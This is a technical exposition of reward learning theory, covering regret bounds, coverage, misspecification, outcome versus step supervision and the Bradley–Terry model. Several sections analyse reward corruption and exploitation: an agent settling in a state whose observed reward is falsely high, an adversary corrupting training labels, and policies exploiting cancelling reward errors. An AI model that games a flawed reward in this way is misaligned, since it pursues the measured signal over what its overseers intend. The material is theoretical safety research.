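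Their first result is a no-free-lunch theorem. If every true reward function and every pattern of corruption is possible, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret of any policy. The proof pairs each environment with another in which the true reward of every state is 1 minus its original value, and the corruption is changed to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true returns over $t$ steps in the two environments add up to $t$, so a higher return in one means an equally lower return in the other. For example, the robot may suspect that the shower reading is false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could equally be the false one.

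Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, since the theorem allows observed and true rewards to be unrelated. A known limit on the average error would rule out most of the mirror images. Their second theorem therefore adds assumptions that make the problem much easier. It assumes that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state from any other and stay there, and that high rewards are common (for instance, at least half of the states that might be corrupt have a true reward of 1/2 or more).

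Two corrupt states among $n$ can produce a long-run regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where the maximum possible is 1. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other in one step, and observed rewards range from $1/n$ to 1. The two corrupt states have their rewards swapped, so the state with the highest observed reward has a true reward of $1/n$, and the state with the lowest has a true reward of 1. An agent that maximises observed reward settles in the first state and receives a true reward of $1/n$ per step instead of 1.

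Everitt and colleagues also consider a more cautious agent, which knows that some states may be corrupt and maximises expected true reward given its beliefs. It does no better in the worst case. After visiting every state, it will generally still prefer one of them, but in some environment with the same observed rewards, that state's true reward is $1/n$ and another's is 1.

We can combine this theorem with evenly spread data. The two misreported states are each wrong by $1-1/n$, so the average error over the $n$ states is

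$$\varepsilon=\frac{2}{n}\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\;\le\;\frac2n.$$

As the number of states $n$ increases, the reward model's average error falls but the policy's regret rises. For $n=1{,}000$, the average error is just under 0.002 and the regret is 0.999. For a million states, the error is about 0.000002 and the regret is 0.999999.

The overrated state causes nearly all the regret. If the other 999 states had correct observed rewards, the average error would halve to 0.000999, but the regret would still be 0.998. The basic bound, rescaled to regret per step, gives 0.999 in that case.

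The result depends on how freely the agent can move. Everitt and colleagues note that, outside bandits and toy problems, an agent can rarely stay in any state it likes. They still assume that it can, partly because the assumption makes the negative result stronger. But an agent that can stay put can also spend all its time in the one bad state. In an environment that kept moving it on, the same two errors would cause a smaller loss.

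They also considered assuming that the observed reward is within a small distance of the true reward in every state, but rejected this because it fails in all their examples, where corrupt states have a high observed reward and little or no true reward. Besides quantilisation, which makes the agent choose partly at random, they propose giving the agent evidence about a state's reward from other states. For example, a person can warn the robot about the shower while it is in the kitchen. If at most $q$ states are corrupt and the agent can observe a given state's reward from more than $2q$ different states, a majority vote among those observations must be correct.

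### Rewards that share features

Data on some states can also help predict the rewards of others if the rewards are related. In the worst cases above, knowing the rewards of 999 states doesn't help predict the reward of the thousandth. Most real rewards are more regular. For example, a robot's reward might depend on the slope, the surface and the distance to the goal in the same way in every cell.

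Theorists describe such regularities by a reward class, the set of reward functions among which training chooses. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, use a measure of coverage that takes the class into account. It is the smallest number $D^2$ such that any two rewards $g$ and $h$ in the class satisfy

$$\big(g(s,a)-h(s,a)\big)^2\;\le\;D^2\;\mathbb E_d\big[(g-h)^2\big]$$

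at every state-action pair. If $D^2$ is small, two rewards in the class cannot agree on the data and differ greatly somewhere else.

Now suppose that the true reward belongs to the class, as the learned reward does by construction. Setting $g=\hat r$ and $h=r$ gives $\varepsilon_\infty\le D\,\varepsilon_2$. The mean squared error also cannot exceed the largest error times the average one, so $\varepsilon_2^2\le\varepsilon_\infty\varepsilon\le D\,\varepsilon_2\,\varepsilon$, and therefore $\varepsilon_2\le D\varepsilon$. Together these give $\varepsilon_\infty\le D^2\varepsilon$ and

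$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{2D^2\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the class contains every possible reward function, two of them can differ only at the rarest pair, so $D^2=1/d_{\min}$ and the bound matches the basic one except for the factor of 2. For a smaller class, $D^2$ can be far below $1/d_{\min}$.

The standard example is a linear reward, which is a weighted sum of $k$ known features: $r(s,a)=\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features and $\theta$ the unknown weights. Let $\Sigma=\mathbb E_d[\phi\phi^\top]$, which records how much the data vary in each direction of feature space. The coverage measure is then

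$$D^2=\max_{s,a}\;\phi(s,a)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(s,a).$$

The average of this expression over the data is always $k$, so its maximum is at least $k$. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in a 1960 paper that some data distribution achieves a maximum of $k$. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) uses this theorem to decide which actions to inspect. Achieving $k$ takes at most $k(k+1)/2$ different pairs, and keeping the maximum below or equal to $2k$ takes only $4k\log\log k+16$. With 20 features, the second number is about 100, regardless of the size of the grid.

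| Grid | State-action pairs | Largest $\varepsilon$, no structure, even data | Largest $\varepsilon$, 20 linear features, ideal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10×10 | 400 | 0.00025 | 0.0025 |
| 100×100 | 40,000 | 0.0000025 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000×1,000 | 4,000,000 | 0.000000025 | 0.0025 |

The plain count of pairs is a special case. If every action has its own feature, $k$ is the number of actions, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) notes that the uniform distribution is ideal.

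The number of features also affects how much damage wrong labels can do. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an adversary who corrupts a fraction $\alpha$ of the data in a task with $H$ steps and linear structure in $k$ features. No algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of $kH\alpha$, whichever distribution the data come from. The paper attributes the factor $k$ to the many separate rewards the learner must estimate from one pool of data, since the adversary can concentrate all the corruption on one of them. On the large grid with even data and no shared features, an adversary could control everything the learner knows about one pair by falsifying the labels on one example in four million.

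### Coverage of features in practice

Engineers seldom get to choose an ideal data distribution. Their data come from what people or an earlier policy did, so $D^2$ can be much larger than $k$. If a feature appears in one example in a thousand and nothing else in the data gives information about its weight, $D^2$ is at least 1,000, even if the class has only three features.

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) explain in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that a learner can estimate the reward of a rarely seen pair well if some frequent pair has nearly the same reward under every function in the class. The density ratio does not account for this similarity.

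The delivery robot's log illustrates the difference. Suppose the footpath saves 100 metres over the road and the ditch saves 200, and the reward class contains only straight-line functions of the distance saved. Two kinds of trip are enough to determine a line, and the log has 900 trips by road and 99 by footpath, so $D^2$ falls from 1,000 to about 40. It does not fall further because predicting the ditch's reward means extrapolating beyond most of the data, which magnifies small errors in the slope.

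For tasks without structure, Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. With a reward class, their upper bound replaces this product with feature coverage averaged over the best policy, times the logarithm of the size of the class. The upper bound still depends on the distance between policy and data, because it contains the density ratio $C_\infty$ as a separate factor.

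Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, derive a rate at which the trained policy's shortfall shrinks that does not depend on the number of features. They assume that the features of any prompt and response lie almost entirely within the directions that $n$ training prompts span, with a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The shortfall is then of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors, and simulations with 24 and 32 features show this rate.

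The assumption is strong when some features are rare. If one prompt in a thousand has a feature that no other prompt shares, a training set of 100 prompts will probably miss it, and the remainder for that prompt will not be small. The constant in front of the rate also grows when the training data barely cover a direction. The policy in this analysis trains on true rewards, so the theorem covers generalization from sampled prompts to new ones but does not bound the effect of errors in a learned reward.

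### The size of the reward class

Features describe how errors carry over from the data to other places, but the number of labels needed to make errors small on the data depends on the size of the class $\mathcal R$. If $\mathcal R$ is finite, the chance that a given seriously wrong candidate fits $N$ noisy labels shrinks exponentially in $N$. To rule out all the wrong candidates at once, $N$ must grow in proportion to $\log|\mathcal R|$. Choosing among a trillion rewards therefore takes about twice as many labels as choosing among a million.

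Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding bound for a model that is fitted by least squares on one distribution and used on another. If the true function is in the class, the mean squared error in use is at most of order

$$\frac{C_\infty\log|\mathcal R|}{N},$$

where $C_\infty$ is the density ratio between the two distributions. No count of states appears. But the coverage factor remains, and it multiplies the number of labels.

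The bound can also depend on the number of states through the size of the reward class. If each state-action pair can have any of ten reward levels, independently of the others, there are $10^{|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}$ reward functions and the logarithm is $2.3\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$. So $\log|\mathcal R|$ is small only if many rewards can be worked out from the others. For a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm may be as large as 11 billion. Useful guarantees for such models need a finer measure of size than the number of parameter settings.

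For infinite classes, theorists replace $|\mathcal R|$ with a covering number, the number of functions needed to approximate every member of the class to a given accuracy. For linear rewards, its logarithm is roughly proportional to $k$. Zhao, Ye and their coauthors use the covering number to analyse a method that collects labels first on the original policy's responses and then on an improved policy's responses. If $1/\eta$ is the weight of the KL penalty and $\epsilon$ is the target regret, the number of labels grows as the logarithm of the covering number times $\max(\eta^2D^2, \eta/\epsilon)$. Poor feature coverage, which makes $D$ large, therefore raises the minimum number of labels but does not add to the number needed when $\epsilon$ is very small.

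### When the true reward is outside the class

All these results with $D^2$ or $\log|\mathcal R|$ assume that the true reward is in the class. When it isn't, the delivery robot can choose badly even with unlimited data and no noise. Its true rewards are 0.5 for the road, 0.8 for the footpath and 0 for the ditch, and no straight line passes through all three. The least-squares line gives 0.50, 0.78 and 1.06, so the robot takes the ditch again, with a regret of 0.8, even though the average error on the log is only 0.004.

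The class contains a safer line, with learned rewards of 0.775, 0.525 and 0.275. Its error is never more than 0.275, and with these rewards the robot takes the road, for a regret of 0.3. Least squares does not select this line, because it fits badly on the road, where 90% of the data are.

Amortila and colleagues call the general problem misspecification amplification. Even if the class contains a function whose error is at most $\zeta$ everywhere, least squares can select one whose mean squared error in use is as large as $C_\infty\zeta^2$, however much data it has. In their construction, one candidate is wrong by $\zeta$ across the whole domain, and another is exact except in a small region that becomes common in use. Both have practically the same error on the training distribution. With $\zeta=0.01$ and $C_\infty=1{,}000$, the second can be wrong by 0.32 in that region.

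They also show that a different fitting method, disagreement-based regression, avoids the amplification. It compares each pair of candidates only on the examples where the two differ by more than a few multiples of $\zeta$, so a candidate cannot offset a large mistake in one place with many tiny advantages elsewhere. With enough data, the chosen candidate's squared error in use is of order $\zeta^2$, whatever the density ratio. This guarantee requires at least one function in the class to be nearly right everywhere, and none of the robot's straight lines is.

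Lattimore and colleagues show how a small misfit can bring back the dependence on the total number of actions. In their setting, a learner sees the exact rewards of some actions and then has to name a good one. If the rewards are within $\zeta$ of a linear function of $k$ features, inspecting the hundred or so well-chosen actions described earlier is enough to find one whose reward is within about $2\zeta(1+\sqrt{2k})$ of the best. For 20 features and a misfit of 0.01, this gap is about 0.15.

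Getting closer can take an extremely large number of inspections. A space with $k$ dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles to each other. If the actions' features point in such directions, a reward of 1 for a single action and 0 for all others is nearly linear, and the learner has to check actions one by one to find the rewarded one. With four million actions and a misfit of 0.25, fewer than 2,000 features are enough for this, and the search takes two million inspections on average. This is a worst case over features, but Lattimore and colleagues note that features drawn at random have a reasonable chance of producing it.

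An ordinary test, which measures average squared error on the distribution that produced the data, would not reveal the problem. Lattimore and colleagues point out that the misfit contributes only $\zeta^2$ to this average, with no factor of $k$. The factor of $k$ appears in the largest error over all actions.

Less misfit is tolerable when the best and second-best actions are closer in value. *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds that losses can keep growing in proportion to time once the misfit exceeds roughly the gap between those two values divided by $\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of features. With a gap of 0.1 and 100 features, the threshold is around 0.01, up to logarithmic factors.

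A learner does better if it keeps receiving true rewards for its own choices. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that trains with a KL penalty of weight $1/\eta$, adds a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain actions, and refits its reward estimate after every round. Over $T$ rounds, the misfit adds a term of order $\eta T\zeta^2$ to the total shortfall. The average shortfall per round therefore settles at about $\eta\zeta^2$ instead of falling to zero, but this amount isn't multiplied by the number of states or the density ratio. A reward model fitted once to a fixed log gets no new data to correct its estimate for the ditch, which is worth nothing.

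Hong and colleagues define $\zeta$ as the largest misfit over all contexts and actions, and their algorithm takes its value as an input. Establishing $\zeta$ from a sample is as hard as establishing the worst-case reward error. Li and colleagues, whose theorem assumes linear rewards, warn that people could underestimate alignment errors if they use such guarantees in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification.

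## How the bound depends on the length of the task

A longer task weakens a regret guarantee even if the number of states stays the same. Reward errors add up over the steps, and density ratios multiply. People also often label only the finished result, so the learner must infer what each step was worth.

### Errors that add up

In a task with $H$ steps, $H$ replaces the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the learned reward is wrong by an average of $\varepsilon_r$ per step under a policy, the policy's learned and true returns differ by at most $H\varepsilon_r$. The basic bound becomes $H\varepsilon/d_{\min}$, where $d$ is now the distribution of state-action pairs over all steps of the logged trajectories.

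How much the factor $H$ weakens the bound depends on the scale of the rewards. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible regret is also $H$. An error of 0.01 per step then adds up to 1% of the largest return, however long the task is, and the basic bound is informative under the same condition as before, $\varepsilon<d_{\min}$. Dividing every reward by $H$ puts the return between 0 and 1 but also divides the errors by $H$, so the total error remains the same fraction of the largest return.

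The factor does matter when the return is at most 1 because rewards are rare. Suppose a maze gives a reward of 1 only for reaching the exit, which ends the task. The reward model also gives 1 for the exit, but it adds 0.01 for every step. If the task can last up to 200 steps, a policy that exits after 50 has a learned return of 1.5, while one that wanders for all 200 without exiting has a learned return of 2. Training therefore selects the second policy, whose regret is 1, the largest possible.

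A reward model usually scores a chatbot's answer only once, after the answer is complete. Only one term of the sum can then be wrong, so this kind of error does not grow with the number of tokens.

Errors in a learned model of the environment grow faster. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, study agents that plan with a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. Suppose every predicted reward is within $\varepsilon_r$ of the truth, and no predicted probability of what happens next is off by more than $\varepsilon_p$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in a policy's predicted return is then at most

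$$H\varepsilon_r+\tfrac12 H(H-1)\,\varepsilon_p.$$

The second term is quadratic because a wrong transition can affect every reward that follows, while a wrong reward affects only one step. Suppose a walking robot earns 1 per step while upright and has a 0.001 chance of falling over for good after each step, but its world model leaves out falls. Over 100 steps, the model predicts a return of 100, but the true expected return is 95.2. The gap is 4.8, close to the bound of 4.95. If the whole return lies between 0 and 1, a wrong transition can change it by at most 1, so the second term shrinks to $(H-1)\varepsilon_p$, which still grows with length.

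Zhu and colleagues turn this bound into a rule for when to trust a world model. The agent departs from a reference policy only if the predicted gain exceeds the combined possible error in the predicted values of the two choices. They prove that such an agent does at least as well on average as the reference policy. If $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ are both 0.001 and we ignore sampling error, the predicted gain must exceed 10.1 at the start of a 100-step task, but only 0.11 with ten steps left.

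A language model doesn't need a world model for its own text, because each new token is appended to the text before it. The bound would include the quadratic term again if training relied on a learned simulation of users or tools.

### Density ratios that multiply

Coverage in a task with $H$ steps has two natural definitions. Let $d_h$ be the distribution of state-action pairs at step $h$ of the data, $d_h^\pi$ the same for a policy, and $P_d(\tau)$ and $P_\pi(\tau)$ the probabilities of a whole trajectory $\tau$. The step-level and trajectory-level coverage of the policy are

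$$C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi)=\max_\tau\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_d(\tau)}.$$

Suppose a robot passes 100 junctions on each trip. In the data, it turns left at each junction with probability 1/1.1, about 91%, independently of the other turns. A trained policy always turns left. The policy's step-level coverage is 1.1, so its behavior at any one junction is almost the same as in the data. But on average only one in $1.1^{100}$ trips in the data has all left turns, so the policy's trajectory-level coverage is about 13,800.

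The table compares this growth with the growth of the errors above, assuming $\varepsilon_r=\varepsilon_p=0.001$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a ratio of 1.1 per step.

| Steps | Return error from rewards | Return error from dynamics | Trajectory-level coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.045 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.95 | 13,800 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | $2.5\times10^{41}$ |

The average coverage coefficient also multiplies across steps if the steps are independent. The delivery robot that takes the ditch on 1% of trips instead of 0.1% has an average coefficient of 1.08 per trip. If a trajectory is a day of 100 trips, the average coefficient is about 2,400 and the worst-case ratio is $10^{100}$. The KL divergence is summed over trips, so it grows from 0.014 per trip to 1.4 per day.

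These products do not matter if every step has its own reward label, because the learner can then estimate each step's reward separately. The gap between a policy's learned and true returns is then at most $H\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{sa}}}\,\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is the root-mean-square error per step.

### Learning from totals

Process supervision labels each step of a trajectory, while outcome supervision gives the whole trajectory a single label. Outcome labels are cheaper to collect, but they determine only the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. If the learned reward is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at the next, the errors cancel in the total of every trajectory that contains both steps. A policy could exploit the error by taking the first step without the second.

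Let $f=\hat r-r$ be the error at one step and $f(\tau)$ its sum along a trajectory. The obvious way to carry a small error over from the data to a policy uses trajectory-level coverage:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[f(\tau)^2]\;\le\;C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi)\,\mathbb E_d[f(\tau)^2].$$

Jia and colleagues prove that step-level coverage can be enough. Their change-of-measure lemma replaces $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ with $H^3C_{\mathrm{sa}}$, times a constant. If a learner fits step rewards to $n$ exact totals by least squares, the true reward is in the class $\mathcal R$, and the return lies between 0 and 1, then with high probability every policy satisfies

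$$|\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi)\,\log|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant.

When the data come from a Markov policy, which chooses each action from the current state alone, the proof uses the fact that earlier and later events are independent given the state at step $h$. If the total error is almost always near zero, the error accumulated before reaching a frequently visited state $s$ must be close to some fixed number $c(s)$ on every visit. Otherwise the later error would have to vary with it to cancel it, which independence rules out. The error from $s$ onward must therefore be close to $-c(s)$.

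The same holds for the next state $s'$, so the error of the step from $s$ to $s'$ must be close to $c(s')-c(s)$. These differences cancel along any path made of common steps, so the total error stays small even if the data never contain the whole path. The remaining errors at individual steps are therefore approximately potential shaping, which does not affect the ranking of policies.

The policy may also take steps that are rare in the data, but it takes each at most $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ times as often as it appears in the data. This could happen at any of the $H$ steps, which contributes one factor of $H$. The small discrepancies along a path can add up over $H$ steps, and squaring their sum contributes the other two factors.

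The lemma gives a better bound only for fairly long tasks. With 100 steps and a ratio of 1.1 per step, $H^3C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is 1.1 million, while $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is 13,800. With the proof's constant of 7,425 included, the lemma gives the smaller factor from about 270 steps at a ratio of 1.1, and from 29 steps at a ratio of 2.

### When step-level coverage fails

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) seems to prove the opposite. It shows that step-level coverage is not enough for a learner that sees only which of two trajectories a person prefers, even if the true reward is a sum of step rewards and the learner has unlimited comparisons.

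The example uses only one state, two steps and two actions, A and B. In one version of the task, A gives a reward of 1 at each step and B gives 0. In the other version, the rewards are swapped. Half of the logged trajectories are A then B, and the other half are B then A.

| Trajectory | Share of the log | Total if A pays | Total if B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B, A | 50% | 1 | 1 |
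| A, A | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every logged trajectory has a total reward of 1 in both versions, so each comparison is equally likely to go either way and gives no information about which version is the true one. The best policy repeats the rewarded action, for a return of 2. Any policy's returns in the two versions add up to 2, so its regret is at least 1 in one of them. Each action makes up half of the data at each step, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ is at most 2 for every policy, but $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ is infinite for the best policy because the log never contains a repeated action.

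The type of feedback does not explain the conflict with the lemma. Exact totals would be just as useless in this example, and Jia and colleagues extend their theorem to comparisons, with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of returns. The question of which policies need coverage does not explain the conflict either, because the log covers them all equally well at each step.

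The two proofs differ in what they assume about the source of the data. Jia and colleagues assume that one Markov policy produced every trajectory, which their proof needs for the independence of past and future. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution over trajectories. In their log, the second action is always the opposite of the first, which no Markov policy can produce when there is only one state. A Markov policy that chose each action half the time would choose the same action twice in half of the trajectories, and the total rewards of 0 and 2 would show which action is rewarded.

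Such a log can easily arise in practice. Suppose one robot always does A then B, and another always does B then A. Each follows a Markov policy (the choice may depend on the step number), but their pooled log has this flaw. The lemma still applies to each robot's share of the log, but neither share covers the best policy.

Adding the previous action to the state makes the pooled log Markov again. But then "A after A" is a separate state-action pair that never appears in the log, so $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ becomes infinite too.

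Zhan and colleagues obtain a guarantee under trajectory-level coverage. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over these rewards, where return is measured relative to a reference distribution of trajectories. With $N$ comparisons, its regret against a comparison policy is at most of order $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{traj}}(\pi^\star)/N}$, times factors for the reward class and the preference model. They also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on coverage and $N$ for rewards that can depend on the whole trajectory. For a restricted reward class, their upper bound replaces $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{traj}}}$ with a coefficient that can be much smaller.

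### Coverage of a single policy

The method of Jia and colleagues that fits a reward model once needs data covering every policy that training might return. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns from the total reward of each trajectory and needs data covering only the comparison policy. The algorithm searches for step rewards and values (estimates of the return still to come) that fit the logged totals and each other, and that make the current policy look as bad as possible relative to the logged behaviour. It then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimated values and repeats both operations.

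If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret after $n$ trajectories is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that one Markov policy produced the data, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that the class of value functions is rich enough to represent the values that arise during the search.

Jia and colleagues scale the whole return to at most 1. Their bound grows as $H^{5/2}$ when converted to rewards of up to 1 per step, so the new bound is better by a factor of $\sqrt H$. To keep regret below a fixed percentage of the largest possible return, doubling the task's length requires four times as many trajectories under the new bound and eight times as many under theirs.

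Ren and Xie also prove that no algorithm can improve on $H^2/\sqrt n$ in general. Their hard case is a chain with one state per step and two actions. Its transitions are deterministic and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)$ is at most 2, so the difficulty can't come from unknown dynamics or poor coverage.

A rough calculation gives the same rate. A label between 0 and $H$ can have noise of order $H$, so $n$ labels determine the value of one action to within about $H/\sqrt n$. $H$ such errors add up to $H^2/\sqrt n$. Labels on single steps have noise of at most 1, so the loss on the same chain would be about $H/\sqrt n$ if the data contain both actions equally often.

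Other tasks are harder even with step labels. Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order $H^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories for reaching a regret of $\epsilon$ with step labels, whereas learning from totals alone requires order $H^4/\epsilon^2$. In the worst case, then, having only totals multiplies the data needed by at most about $H$.

### Outcomes that depend on every step

The results for totals assume that the return is a sum, but many outcomes are not sums. A proof, for example, fails if any step is invalid. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) describes a process with 100 steps, each independently correct with probability 0.99. The expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all of them are correct is 37%.

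Ren and Xie show that learning from such outcomes can take exponentially many trajectories. In their all-success task, the outcome is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They construct a family of tasks with known right and wrong actions only in hindsight, deterministic transitions and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}(\pi^\star)\le2$, in which any learner's worst-case expected regret is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

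With 30 steps, a regret below 1/8 requires more than 268 million trajectories. If each of the $H$ steps in the data is a random choice between a right and a wrong action, only one trajectory in $2^H$ succeeds, and almost every failure looks the same. Labels on each step would reveal the right actions after a few trajectories.

Efficient learning is also possible for some other ways of combining step rewards. One of Ren and Xie's conditions is that different step rewards produce noticeably different outcomes. They measure this by the largest ratio of the squared differences in step rewards to the squared difference in outcomes, averaged over the data. This condition is sufficient but not always necessary. For a plain sum, the ratio can be infinite because raising one step's reward by 0.1 and lowering another's by 0.1 leaves every total unchanged, yet totals are enough to learn a good policy.

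Emadi instead asks how well final outcomes reveal whether an early step was correct. The analysis covers both production lines and chains of reasoning. It describes each stage by an abstract state, such as the quality grade of a part or the content of an argument regardless of its wording. With each later stage, the states that follow a good step become harder to distinguish from those that follow a bad one. If each stage multiplies the signal about whether step $t$ was correct by a factor $\eta < 1$, the signal that reaches the outcome is proportional to $\eta^{H-t}$.

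In one of Emadi's examples, a factory has 10,000 test wafers, an initial signal strength of 0.2 and $\eta=0.85$. Final tests can assess steps up to about 47 stages before the end, so a line with 50 stages needs an intermediate check. With $\eta=0.90$, the limit is 72 stages. Both figures come from $\log(10{,}000\times0.2)/\log(1/\eta)$. Because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of wafers, doubling that number at $\eta=0.85$ adds only about four stages.

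Fading signals do not by themselves imply high regret. If the outcome is nearly the same whether an early step was good or bad, that step hardly matters, as long as the later steps go on as they did in the data. But the trained policy's later steps may be much better than those in the data, and the early step can then matter a lot. In the all-success task, for example, taking the right first action almost never changes the outcome when the remaining actions are random, but it determines whether a policy that gets all the others right succeeds.

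### Agents that collect their own data

An agent that tries out its own policies can improve poor coverage. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that receive only one total after each attempt. Their guarantee uses the coverability of a task, $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$. This is the step-level coverage that the best possible data distribution would provide for the worst-covered policy. If the return lies between 0 and 1, the number of attempts needed for a regret of $\epsilon$ is of order

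$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}H^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

times a measure of the size of the reward and value classes. This is only about a factor of $H$ more than a comparable method needs with labels on each step.

The algorithm estimates rewards and values together and favours combinations that predict a high return, so the agent tests its most optimistic guesses. A simpler procedure fits a reward model first and then explores using that model. In the worst case this never succeeds, because a wrong reward model can keep the agent away from the experiences that would correct it.

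The same paper contains an exponential separation between outcome and process supervision for tasks with only two steps, known transitions and a reward that is a function of a weighted sum of $k$ features. With a label for each step, an agent can learn a policy with regret at most $\epsilon$ in about $k^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts. With only the total reward for each attempt, the number of attempts needed to reach a regret of 0.1 is exponential in $k$.

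The task always has two steps, so the exponential growth here comes from the number of features. The proof shows that learning from total rewards is as hard as a known search problem in which the reward is zero for nearly all actions and rises only near one unknown direction. The guarantee based on coverability does not use features, so the two results are compatible. But the separation limits the earlier remedy for large environments, because features that make rewards easy to learn when the agent sees the reward at each step may not help when it sees only the total.

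### Why the distinction disappears for text

For a language model that writes one token at a time, the two kinds of coverage coincide, because only one path leads to each state. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ the tokens of a response, padded to length $H$ if it is shorter. The probability of the state-action pair at step $h$ is then

$$d_h^\pi(s_h,a_h)=\rho(x)\prod_{i=1}^{h}\pi(y_i\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}),$$

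where $\rho(x)$ is the probability of the prompt. At $h=H$ the right-hand side is the probability of the complete trajectory. The largest ratio over final state-action pairs is therefore $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$, and $C_{\mathrm{sa}}$ cannot be smaller than that.

It cannot be larger either, since step-level coverage never exceeds trajectory-level coverage in any task. So $C_{\mathrm{sa}}=C_{\mathrm{traj}}$.

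Similarly, the average coverage coefficient never falls as a response gets longer, so it is largest for the complete text. The density ratio of an unfinished response is the average of the ratios of its possible completions, weighted by how often they occur in the data. Averaging these ratios before squaring them cannot increase the mean square, so the coefficient for an unfinished response is at most that of its completions.

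Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their step-level bound essentially reduces to a trajectory-level one for text. They expect it to help with problems such as robot control, where many paths can lead to the same state. Their assumption that the data is Markov always holds for text, because the state contains the whole history. But for text, their lemma multiplies $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ by $H^3$, whereas the obvious inequality uses $C_{\mathrm{traj}}$ alone.

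A coarser description of the state could in principle restore the difference. Emadi points out that "Therefore x = 5" and "Thus we conclude x equals 5" have the same content, and merging such states would let many paths lead to one state. The lemma would apply exactly only if the reward and the language model's next step depended on the content alone, but in practice the model's continuation also depends on the wording.

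The direct bound on the gap between a policy's learned and true returns is $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{traj}}}\,\varepsilon_2$, where $\varepsilon_2$ is here the root-mean-square error of the score for a whole response. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1 and every token of some response becomes 1.1 times as likely. The bound is then informative only if $\varepsilon_2$ is below 0.0085 when the response has 100 tokens, or below $2\times10^{-21}$ when it has 1,000.

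But a longer response does not necessarily have a larger ratio. As in the earlier calculation for restricted data, keeping only the best twentieth of responses gives $C_{\mathrm{traj}}=20$ at any length. For a response of 1,000 tokens, this is a ratio of 1.003 per token.

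## Learning rewards from comparisons

The bounds so far depend on the error in the reward, but people who label data for a chatbot usually pick the better of two responses rather than assign rewards. A reward model trained on these choices can predict them almost perfectly and still have large errors in its rewards.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual link between rewards and choices is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$, it gives the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ as

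$$\Pr(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. When the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and when they differ by 5, it has a 99.3% chance. Engineers fit the reward model by looking for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

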